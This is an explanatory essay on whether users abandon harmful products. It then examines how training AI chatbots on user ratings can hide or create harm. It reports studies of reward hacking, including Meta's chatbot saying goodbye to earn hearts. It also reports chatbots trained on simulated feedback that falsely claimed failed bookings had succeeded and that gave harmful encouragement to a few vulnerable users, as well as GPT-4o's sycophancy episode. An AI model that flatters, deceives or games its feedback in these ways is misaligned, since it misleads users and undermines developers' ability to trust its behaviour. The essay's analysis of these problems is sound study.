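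Five cases can't prove that these conditions matter. They were chosen because their outcomes were already known, and other cases might have shown a different pattern. The match could also be due to chance. If exactly two of the five products had some irrelevant feature, the probability that they would be the two that kept their users is 1 in 10. With five independent features of this kind, the probability that at least one would match is about 41%. Substitutes, habit and shared infrastructure also follow the same pattern across the table, so it can't show which of them affected whether users stayed. Cigarettes offer weak evidence that shared infrastructure isn't necessary, since they kept most of their users for decades with almost none.

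Airline crashes don't fit the pattern. A crash kills people instantly, everyone knows which airline was involved, and rivals often fly the same route. Yet one study that Freedman and colleagues cite found that accidents had little or no effect on demand for the airline's flights. Maloney suggests that people may see a crash as bad luck, which gives them little reason to expect another. In research with Mitchell, he found that insurers charged an airline more only after crashes that were arguably its fault. Even when a close substitute exists, then, people must expect the harm to happen again before they leave, as Tylenol buyers did when nobody knew how many bottles contained cyanide.

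### Three uses of AI

Companion apps will probably keep most of the users who are already attached to them, because the habit is strong and a rival app can't supply the same companion. Any harm is likely to build slowly, and a lonely user may not blame the app for her loneliness. But she doesn't use the app to talk to her friends, so she could leave without losing touch with them.

People are more likely to leave a product before they become attached to it. After a widely reported death, parents may keep their children away from all companion apps, including apps from careful companies, much as recalls by some toy makers led parents to avoid toys from makers that had recalled nothing. But parents have less control over apps than over toys, because a teenager can install a free app without asking anyone to buy it.

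A programmer often finds out within minutes that code from an AI assistant doesn't run, and she knows which assistant wrote it. Several companies sell similar tools, so if one becomes noticeably less reliable than the others, its customers will probably leave quickly, as Tylenol's did. They are much less likely to leave over a security flaw that, like lead in paint, stays hidden until somebody tests for it.

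Giving up AI assistants altogether would be harder, because a team can reorganize its work around them, much as people rebuilt cities around cars. Suppose a team of ten programmers uses assistants to take on twice as much work, and after two years the assistants have written most of its code. To go back to writing code by hand, the team would have to drop half its customers or hire ten more people. A single programmer who stopped using the assistants would still have to maintain the AI-written code.

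**AI search results.** A reader who does spot an error in the AI summary at the top of a search page may blame the websites it drew on. The links below the summary are a close substitute, so she will most likely skip it only for some searches, such as the dose of a medicine, and still read it for others, such as the date of a film. She is unlikely to switch search engines, because using one is a habit and rivals may show similar summaries.

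Even that small exit could become harder, because many websites depend on visitors for their income. Suppose a medical site needs 10,000 visits a month to pay its writers and gets 12,000. If a quarter of its visitors start reading the AI summary instead, the site falls to 9,000 visits and closes. The other three-quarters, who still preferred the site, lose it too.

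## Does continued use show that the benefits outweigh the harm?

People may keep using a harmful product because, for them, the benefits outweigh the harm. *Revealed preference* means inferring from people's choices what is good for them by their own standards. About half of American adults use chatbots, and most of them could stop tomorrow. If they continue, the argument goes, chatbots must do them more good than harm.

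Continued use shows that the benefits outweigh the harm only if users know about the harm, act on settled preferences rather than impulses they would disown, have real alternatives, and bear the harm themselves. When all four conditions hold, an outsider who calls the product bad for its users is claiming to know better than they do what it is worth to them.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi applied this reasoning to cigarettes in Regulation's *New Cigarette Paternalism* (2002). He wrote that because smokers bear most of the risks of smoking, standard economics gives governments little reason for broad efforts to discourage it. The US Food and Drug Administration also used the idea when it assessed graphic warnings for cigarette packets. It halved its estimate of the benefits to allow for the pleasure that quitters would lose, according to Chicago Policy Review's *To Smoke or Not to Smoke* (2014).

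### Did smokers know the risk?

*Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (Viscusi, 1990) used a national survey that asked 3,119 people how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. Smokers and non-smokers both guessed far too high, and people with higher guesses were less likely to smoke. In a 1997 survey, the average answer was 47, while scientists' estimates ranged from 6 to 13. Taken literally, these results imply that accurate information would make people smoke more.

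In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1998) argued that a person can give a high estimate of a risk she is taking and still not understand it. A teenager who smokes may have no idea what it is like to have lung cancer, may think the estimate applies to other smokers, or may believe that the danger starts later. Slovic surveyed students at an Oregon high school, and about a third of the 50 who smoked at least six cigarettes a day agreed that smoking a pack a day carried "really no risk at all" for the first few years.

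Many young smokers also expected to quit. In a national study that Slovic cited, 32% of high school seniors who smoked at least a pack a day predicted that they would probably or definitely not be smoking in five years. Five to six years later, only 13% of the pack-a-day smokers had quit, and 72% still smoked at least a pack a day.

Viscusi had answers to much of this. Surveys that find smokers too optimistic usually ask them to compare themselves with the average smoker, and most people dislike rating themselves below average. He reported that the bias disappeared when people rated their own risk and other people's on separate scales. In a 1993 poll, 65% of smokers thought smoking had already damaged their health. Quitting was possible, since by 2000 the United States had almost as many former smokers as current ones.

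He also doubted that smokers who said they wanted to quit meant it. Researchers in the Philadelphia area asked 11,709 smokers whether they would be interested in a clinic to help them quit, and 41% said yes. Only about 150 people, just over 1% of those asked, used it. But those who said yes and stayed away weren't necessarily just being polite. Some may have desperately wanted to quit but kept putting it off, and others may have tried to quit without a clinic.

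The dispute went on for years. Slovic (2000), in *Rejoinder*, called Viscusi's methods "deeply flawed". Viscusi defended his methods when he testified for the tobacco companies in the US government's lawsuit against them.

Better survey questions have partly settled whether smokers understand the risk. In *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (2017), Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues asked current and former smokers how many of 1,000 people who had never smoked would get lung cancer, and how many of 1,000 who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years. In a telephone survey in 2000, the average guess for the smokers was 48%. The researchers put the true figure at about 3%. But people also greatly overestimated the risk for non-smokers, so about three-quarters of them underestimated how much smoking multiplies the risk. Smoking multiplied it by about seven, but the median answer implied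 2.5.

In all three of Krosnick and colleagues' surveys, people who thought smoking multiplied the risk by a larger factor were more likely to have quit. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that belief was associated with a 14 to 18 percentage point higher chance of having quit. High estimates of smokers' overall risk showed no such association. The surveys can't prove that the belief made people quit, because some former smokers may have raised their estimates of the risk after quitting.

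These results only partly support Slovic. Someone weighing harms against benefits should care about how much risk smoking adds, not how many times it multiplies a small baseline risk, and most people overestimated the added risk too. But they don't seem to have acted on that estimate. If smokers' decisions depend on something other than the risk they report in a survey, an answer that is accurate or even too high doesn't show that they weighed the harm and accepted it.

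Chatbot users can be well informed in the same limited way. Suppose a user believes that 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, when the true figure is 5%. By Viscusi's measure she is well aware of the risk, because she overestimates it, but she may still not recognize a wrong answer when she reads one. For slow harms, such as losing the ability to write without help, nobody yet has a reliable figure to compare her guess with.

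### The bowl of chips

*Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) found that 71.5% of American smokers in 2014 said they would not start smoking if they had it to do over again. About 8% said they would, and the rest didn't know. Earlier American surveys, which offered different answer choices, found even more regret.

Regret doesn't prove that a decision was a mistake, since people also regret losing a sensible bet. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that a person could even choose an addiction rationally. In their theory, a smoker plans ahead and cuts down today if she expects the price to rise next month. But according to VoxEU's *The cigarette smoker as two-self economic man*, economists haven't found convincing proof of this theory.

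A different theory starts from the idea that a person can want conflicting things. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will put it somewhere else. A host who goes only by what people eat will refill it either way. That would be fine if the bowl held salad, but if the guest wants the chips gone, a kind host will do as much harm as a careless one.

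Their model gives each user of an online platform an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to each item the user sees. If it likes the item, the user goes straight on to the next one; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing what the impulsive self is like. The researchers treat the reflective self's interests as the user's real interests.

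The model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the user still wants more.
- *w* is the value of what she could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her reflective self wants another.
- *m* is the chance that an item is "moreish", meaning that her impulsive self carries on regardless.

A visit has two phases. At first the user is glad to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − w from each. Then she has had enough, but she stays for another m/(1 − m) items on average because her impulsive self keeps going. Each of these gives her nothing and costs her w. Adding the phases together gives

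value of a visit = (v − w)/(1 − q) − mw/(1 − m)

length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

Making the content more moreish therefore lengthens visits and lowers their value. Suppose v = 2 and w = 1:

| Content | q | m | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
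| More to enjoy, not moreish | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The platform can measure how long people stay but not how much they benefit, so it can't tell the last two rows apart. A platform that wanted only to make its users happy, and took longer visits as a sign of happiness, might choose either. If it can vary only how moreish the content is, the content with the longest visits leaves the user with no net benefit. She stops visiting if the content becomes any more moreish, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily to 20 items and then fall to zero.

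Engagement can be a misleading measure even when nobody has a self-control problem. Suppose the platform pads its content, so that v falls to 1.4 and q rises to 0.95, with m still at zero. The user then needs 20 items to get what she came for, and the value of her visit drops from 10 to 8. A chatbot could do this by spreading a simple answer over several messages.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a good guide when nothing a platform offers is very hard to stop using and all of it is about equally valuable. A platform can check for problems by suggesting breaks. Users who still want more will continue afterwards, while many of those who kept going only because they found it hard to stop will leave.

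Part of the revealed-preference argument still holds in this model. Since the reflective self decides whether to open the app, a user who keeps coming back must expect at least as much benefit from it as from her next best option. She may be wrong if she misjudges her own behaviour, as people did in the experiments that paid them to use social media less.

The model is theoretical and was designed for feeds of posts and videos. It may fit chatbots less well, because a chatbot user usually has to think of what to type, which gives her reflective self a chance to intervene. The model also assumes that the reflective self is right, but someone who enjoys an evening and disapproves of it the next morning could be judging herself too harshly.

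### Better than what?

Choosing a product shows only that it is better than the alternatives a person has at the time. If the product has made those alternatives worse, as cars did to streetcars, its popularity isn't evidence that its existence makes people better off. Sometimes the alternatives are poor for other reasons. Angela, for example, had lost the people who might have advised her before she came to depend on her chatbot. Taking it away would probably hurt her, and her continued use is good evidence that it helps her compared with having nobody, though poor evidence that it gives good advice.

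### People who never chose

Even a fully informed user with perfect self-control has no selfish reason to consider how her choices harm other people. Viscusi accepted that harm to others could justify rules, but he thought targeted ones, such as non-smoking areas, were enough. He calculated that smoking saved the rest of society 32 cents a pack in insurance and pension costs, largely because smokers die earlier and collect less in pensions, but that figure excludes their families' losses.

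Grok's sexualised images are a much clearer case of harm to outsiders. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted on X in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children. Its definition included swimwear, and some users may have altered pictures of themselves, so not all of these were abuse. But the group estimated that about 23,000 showed children.

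During those nine days, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. He did not mention the images, and other news may also have drawn people to X. Still, anyone judging Grok by its usage would have thought it was doing better than ever.

One woman posted "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok. Virginia alleged that restricting image generation to paying users had merely made the abuse profitable (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). The company replied that such images had no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

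If Virginia is right, some subscribers were paying for the harm itself. Revealed preference would then be misleading, because these users' greater willingness to pay would look like a greater benefit but would mean they made more of the harmful images.

### The cost of overriding users

None of this justifies outsiders deciding for everyone else. Viscusi observed that policymakers tend not to smoke, and so tend to see any decision to smoke as a mistake. People who make rules about AI could have the same bias. A professor who grew up speaking English gives up little by banning chatbots from students' writing, but the ban may take away the help that lets a student working in a second language compete.

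Viscusi also argued in *Regulation* that if people's failure to think ahead justifies regulating cigarettes, it would justify controlling their marriages, education and mortgages too. Governments do intervene in some of these, but often lightly. American law gives many people who refinance their home with a new lender three days to change their minds, which protects hasty borrowers and barely inconveniences careful ones. A time limit that users can set for themselves works similarly.

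A product can do more good than harm and still cause harm worth preventing, because there are usually options besides banning it or leaving it alone. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot. It gives 900 of them 20 units of benefit each and does 100 units of harm to each of the other 100, who don't realise it. The total benefit is 18,000 and the total harm is 10,000, so a ban would do more harm than good. But a safeguard that prevented the harm and inconvenienced each of the 900 users by 2 units would avoid 10,000 units of harm and take away only 1,800 units of benefit.

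How strongly continued use indicates a benefit depends on who is using the product and for what. It is good evidence when a programmer tests an assistant's code, sees it fail occasionally, and could switch to a rival in minutes. It is much weaker evidence when a teenager talks to an AI companion until two in the morning and wishes the next day that he had slept. Even the programmer has shown only that she prefers the assistant with its faults to her other options, which don't include the same assistant without them.

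## What does user feedback teach an AI developer about harm?

Besides looking at whether people keep using a chatbot, developers collect user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and train new models on it. This works well for faults that users notice at once, such as code that doesn't run, but badly for harm that users enjoy, discover late or never discover. In those cases, training on their ratings can make a model more harmful.

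### How a rating changes a model

A company logs each rating with its conversation. Some companies also show users two answers and ask which is better. Most answers get no rating, so the company trains a second AI, called a *reward model*, to predict how users would rate any answer. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers with higher predicted ratings. Before releasing the new version, it usually runs an *A/B test*, in which it gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

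*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each of these steps for Meta's chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, and about one message in 1,000 got one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained versions of the chatbot to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety. Other reward models, trained on data from paid experts, scored helpfulness and safety.

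In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts got 28% more of them, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. It also scored 16% lower on helpfulness. A version with a third as much weight on hearts got 9.7% more of them and scored 4% lower on helpfulness. Because so few messages got hearts, the test shows little about what users thought of the rest.

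The chatbot became more cheerful but began saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said it to people who were still talking. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Meta's researchers could spot it because repeated goodbyes are absurd.

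When users choose between two answers, developers often assume that

chance that a user prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one, the flattering answer scores about 0.41 higher.

Training can amplify this mild preference. Meta had its chatbot write four answers to each prompt, then trained it on the one with the best score. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers are flattering and that these always outscore the rest. A set of four will include at least one flattering answer 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% of the time. If the chatbot learns to copy the top-scoring answers perfectly, 59% of its answers will be flattering after one round of training and 97% after two, although 40% of users preferred the plain answer. Developers limit this effect by also rewarding other qualities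 and by penalising the chatbot for changing too much.

### Faults that users report well

If thousands of programmers give a thumbs-down to code that doesn't run, the AI developer can use those ratings to correct the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong".

Ratings also predict some later behaviour. Han and colleagues found that people who gave a larger share of thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to be using Meta's chatbot in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a 0.95 correlation with the rate of hearts in live tests. Meta could therefore use the score to predict before a release whether users would react well to a new version, but could not tell from it whether that version would be good for them.

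Users also notice needless refusals. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program and gets a lecture on violence can see that the chatbot has misunderstood. But people rarely reward a refusal they deserved. Meta's reward model penalised some appropriate refusals, and filtering unsafe examples out of its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score to counteract the penalty. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

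User feedback works well for much of what people do with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found that about 40% of them concerned software development. Feedback can therefore make a product better for millions of people while missing serious harm to others. It may even become less informative as a product improves. If two versions both write working code, users will probably choose between them for other reasons, such as tone.

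### When the unhappiest users leave

Ratings come only from people who are still using the product. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and harms 100 of them. Of the 900 unharmed users, 80% are satisfied, compared with 20% of the harmed ones. That makes 720 + 20 = 740 satisfied users, or 74%. If 60 of the harmed users leave and 20% of the remaining 40 are satisfied, the satisfied share rises to 728 of 940, or 77%, although the chatbot is no better.

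| What happens | Users | Satisfied users | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |
| 60 harmed users leave | 940 | 728 | 77% |
| 60 new users then replace them | 1,000 | 772 | 77% |
| All 100 harmed users leave instead | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| The developer removes the harm and nobody leaves | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

In the third row, the chatbot is assumed to harm one in ten of the newcomers too. The developer then sees as many users as before and higher satisfaction. In the last two rows, driving away everyone who was harmed produces the same satisfaction as removing the harm.

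Departures also distort the next round of training. If everyone rates equally often, the harmed users supply 10% of the ratings at first but only 4% after 60 of them have left. The developer could correct for this by counting everyone who left as dissatisfied, which would put satisfaction among the original 1,000 users at 73%. But that would mislabel people who left for unrelated reasons, such as finishing their degree.

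A week-long A/B test mostly avoids this problem because few people have had time to leave, but it ends before slow harms appear. A longer test can catch them only if the company keeps track of everyone who started it.

### Harm that comes late or stays hidden

A user who asks whether to confront her sister may like the chatbot's advice, give it a thumbs-up and fall out with her sister a week later. The company's records will still show a positive rating unless somebody asks her again.

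Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, studied this kind of risk in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used AI to classify the conversations without reading them themselves. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead the user to false beliefs or that the user was handing moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. In the most common severe form, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, for example by telling a user that the government really was watching him. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Even if every one of those conversations got a thumbs-down, Claude's overall approval would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

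The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. That alone doesn't show that users liked being harmed, since someone who asked for help wording a difficult message may have got what she needed. The researchers therefore looked for signs that harm had already happened.

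| Sign of harm in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had made a moral judgement that went against their own values | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

Users who had acted against their values often said so. Some sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then told Claude "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they saw nothing to complain about. Feedback therefore revealed harm only when users recognised it within the conversation.

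The method partly explains the contrast. The researchers often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The low ratings don't show how people rate advice that they regret only later, or that hurts them without their realising it. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

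A reward model doesn't have to reflect users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and checked which answers the reward model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. The reward model was less biased than raw user ratings, but it would not have corrected the problem.

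### Harm that users enjoy

Some harmful answers, such as flattery, are pleasant to read. As in the potato chip example, what people enjoy in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading AI models and found that, on average, they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models still endorsed the user 51% of the time.

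The researchers then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed what the person had done and the other did not. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants in this experiment and two others about imagined conflicts, 2,405 people in all, rated sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality.

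A developer that trained on those ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair", so many seem to have thought they were rewarding good advice. The ratings came only from participants, so they left out the views of any friend who never got an apology.

In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so some of the people the chatbot supported may have been in the right. The experiment compared endorsement with disapproval but had no neutral version. It also measured whether people said they would return, not whether they did.

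Later studies support the main finding but suggest that users' preference for flattery has limits. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it had given the most useful advice. Nearly half preferred one of the other two, so a company that gave everyone the sycophantic chatbot would be going against their preference.

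Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary model with versions of it instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, they rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found the accurate version less respectful than any of the others.

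The sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) similarly found that people trusted a moderately supportive chatbot more than a critical one, but that in most cases trust fell again when the chatbot became openly flattering. User ratings may therefore keep a chatbot from becoming openly flattering while still making it less likely to tell people they are wrong.

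A chatbot may be able to disagree with users without losing their approval. The instructions in Naveed and Fain's experiment could have changed the chatbot's manner as well as its accuracy, and people may have disliked a cold tone more than the disagreement. If so, a developer could raise the accurate version's ratings by making it warmer. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not make sycophantic answers more or less harmful, which suggests that developers can adjust tone and honesty separately.

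### Training that targets a few users

Training on feedback can produce harm that hardly anyone sees. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models that are now several generations old. They took a model that Meta had trained to be safe, had other AI models play its users and rate it, and trained it repeatedly on those ratings.

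In one set-up, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had succeeded. In another set-up, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and some gave good ratings to answers that encouraged it.

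The chatbot gave harmful encouragement even when only 2% of the simulated users would reward it. It identified these users from clues in their background, such as signs of being easily led, and gave the other 98% sensible advice. An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve of sensible advice 80% of the time, while the other 20 approve of it 50% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sensible advice earns 794 approvals, while giving those 20 users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice earns 802. Average approval rises from 79.4% to 80.2%, so a developer who looked only at that number would think the chatbot had improved.

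Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed the change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but didn't help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers then had another AI remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking set-up the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

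These experiments used simulated users, whom the researchers had instructed to reward bad behaviour. The results show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them. The Claude ratings are some evidence that real users sometimes reward conversations that mislead them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that it soon had to reverse. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

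According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, newer data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

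A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it has 60%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The flattering answer comes out ahead once ratings have more than a third of the weight.

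Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in A/B tests preferred the answers from an updated version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI's specialists in the chatbot's personality thought the update seemed off, and some staff discussed its sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the specialists' unease against the favourable A/B results. It released the update on the basis of those results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

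Public complaints began immediately. ChatGPT told one user, who was mocking it, that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. By Sunday 27 April, two days after finishing the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and thanked the people who had spoken up.

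Complaints succeeded where ratings had failed, perhaps because users could compare notes. Someone may believe ChatGPT when it calls her business idea brilliant, but she will have doubts when she sees that it has told other users the same thing. Users can also name the fault in a complaint, as Hirschman expected of voice, whereas a thumbs-down shows only that they were displeased. Most users may still have liked the update, and the complaints may have come from a vocal minority. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this.

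Users disagree about whether sycophancy is a fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found serious concern about sycophancy in roughly 9% of them, including worries that it would validate harmful thoughts. Other users valued the constant support and compared it to therapy. A developer that only counted complaints and compliments would receive conflicting feedback.

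The complaints led to a reversal that removed the most laughable flattery but left a milder form in place. OpenAI restored a version from March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version partly because it was better at maths, science and coding.

People suffering more serious harm had not necessarily complained. In March, Altman and other executives had received emails from users describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT, which they said understood them as nobody ever had. These emails were among the first signs of trouble, though they read like praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress,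 so it depended heavily on what users chose to tell it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The campaign group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations.

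In October, after the protests over GPT-4o's removal, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. If some people had been using ChatGPT heavily because it fed their delusions, making it safer would reduce their use and so count as a loss on that measure.

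## What can correct AI where user feedback fails?

Users usually rate a product before they know how things turned out, and people who have stopped using it or never used it don't rate it at all. Developers can fill some of these gaps by asking users better questions. To fill the rest, they need reports from doctors, families and investigators, and someone must have the power to make them act on those reports.

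### Asking again later

A user who liked a chatbot's advice but later regretted taking it could correct her rating if asked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether such later ratings would train a better chatbot. Their chatbot advised shoppers and could see product details that the shoppers couldn't, such as a television's resolution. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of the chat and another on *hindsight feedback*, ratings given after the shopper had made a decision and learned how it turned out. During training, an AI model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes.

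As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the purchases got worse. In one case this version claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed, when neither did. The version trained on hindsight told the truth, which was that none of the options had it. The researchers then tried both versions on 200 real people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
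|---|---|---|
| Average rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer with only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. They depend on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by overselling.

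Shopping is an easy case, though, because a buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution. Nobody can tell a user whether she would have been happier if she had stayed with her husband. Even in the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly put off a good television would never have found out. This matters because one of the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to talk users out of bookings it couldn't make.

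With real users, a developer could ask two weeks later how the advice turned out, but the results would depend on who replied. Suppose advice goes badly for 100 of 1,000 users, or 10%, and 20% of the other 900 reply. If 40% of the unlucky users reply, because they are angry, 18% of the replies will describe a bad outcome. If only 10% of them reply, because they have stopped opening the app, the figure will be 5%. Paying a small random sample to answer would give a better estimate than emailing everybody.

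Interviewing a random sample of people who have left can also reveal harms. If 1,000 users leave in a month and 50 of them left because of a harm, interviews with 60 randomly chosen leavers have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 50. That person can explain what happened, which they couldn't do on a cancellation form that offers only "too expensive" and "no longer need it". But interviews can't reach a user who has died, and they reveal only harms that people have connected to the product.

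### Paying people to stop

Researchers can find harms that users haven't noticed by paying randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a while and comparing them with users who carry on. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, used this method with Facebook users before the 2018 American elections. People who gave up Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone.

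Two larger experiments followed in 2020. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report that people who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.041. Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move a person from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd.

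Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran a similar trial with AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, paid them at a rate of $40 a week, and blocked the main services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, whose members also saw other people in person more often. The groups did not differ significantly in working time or emotional state.

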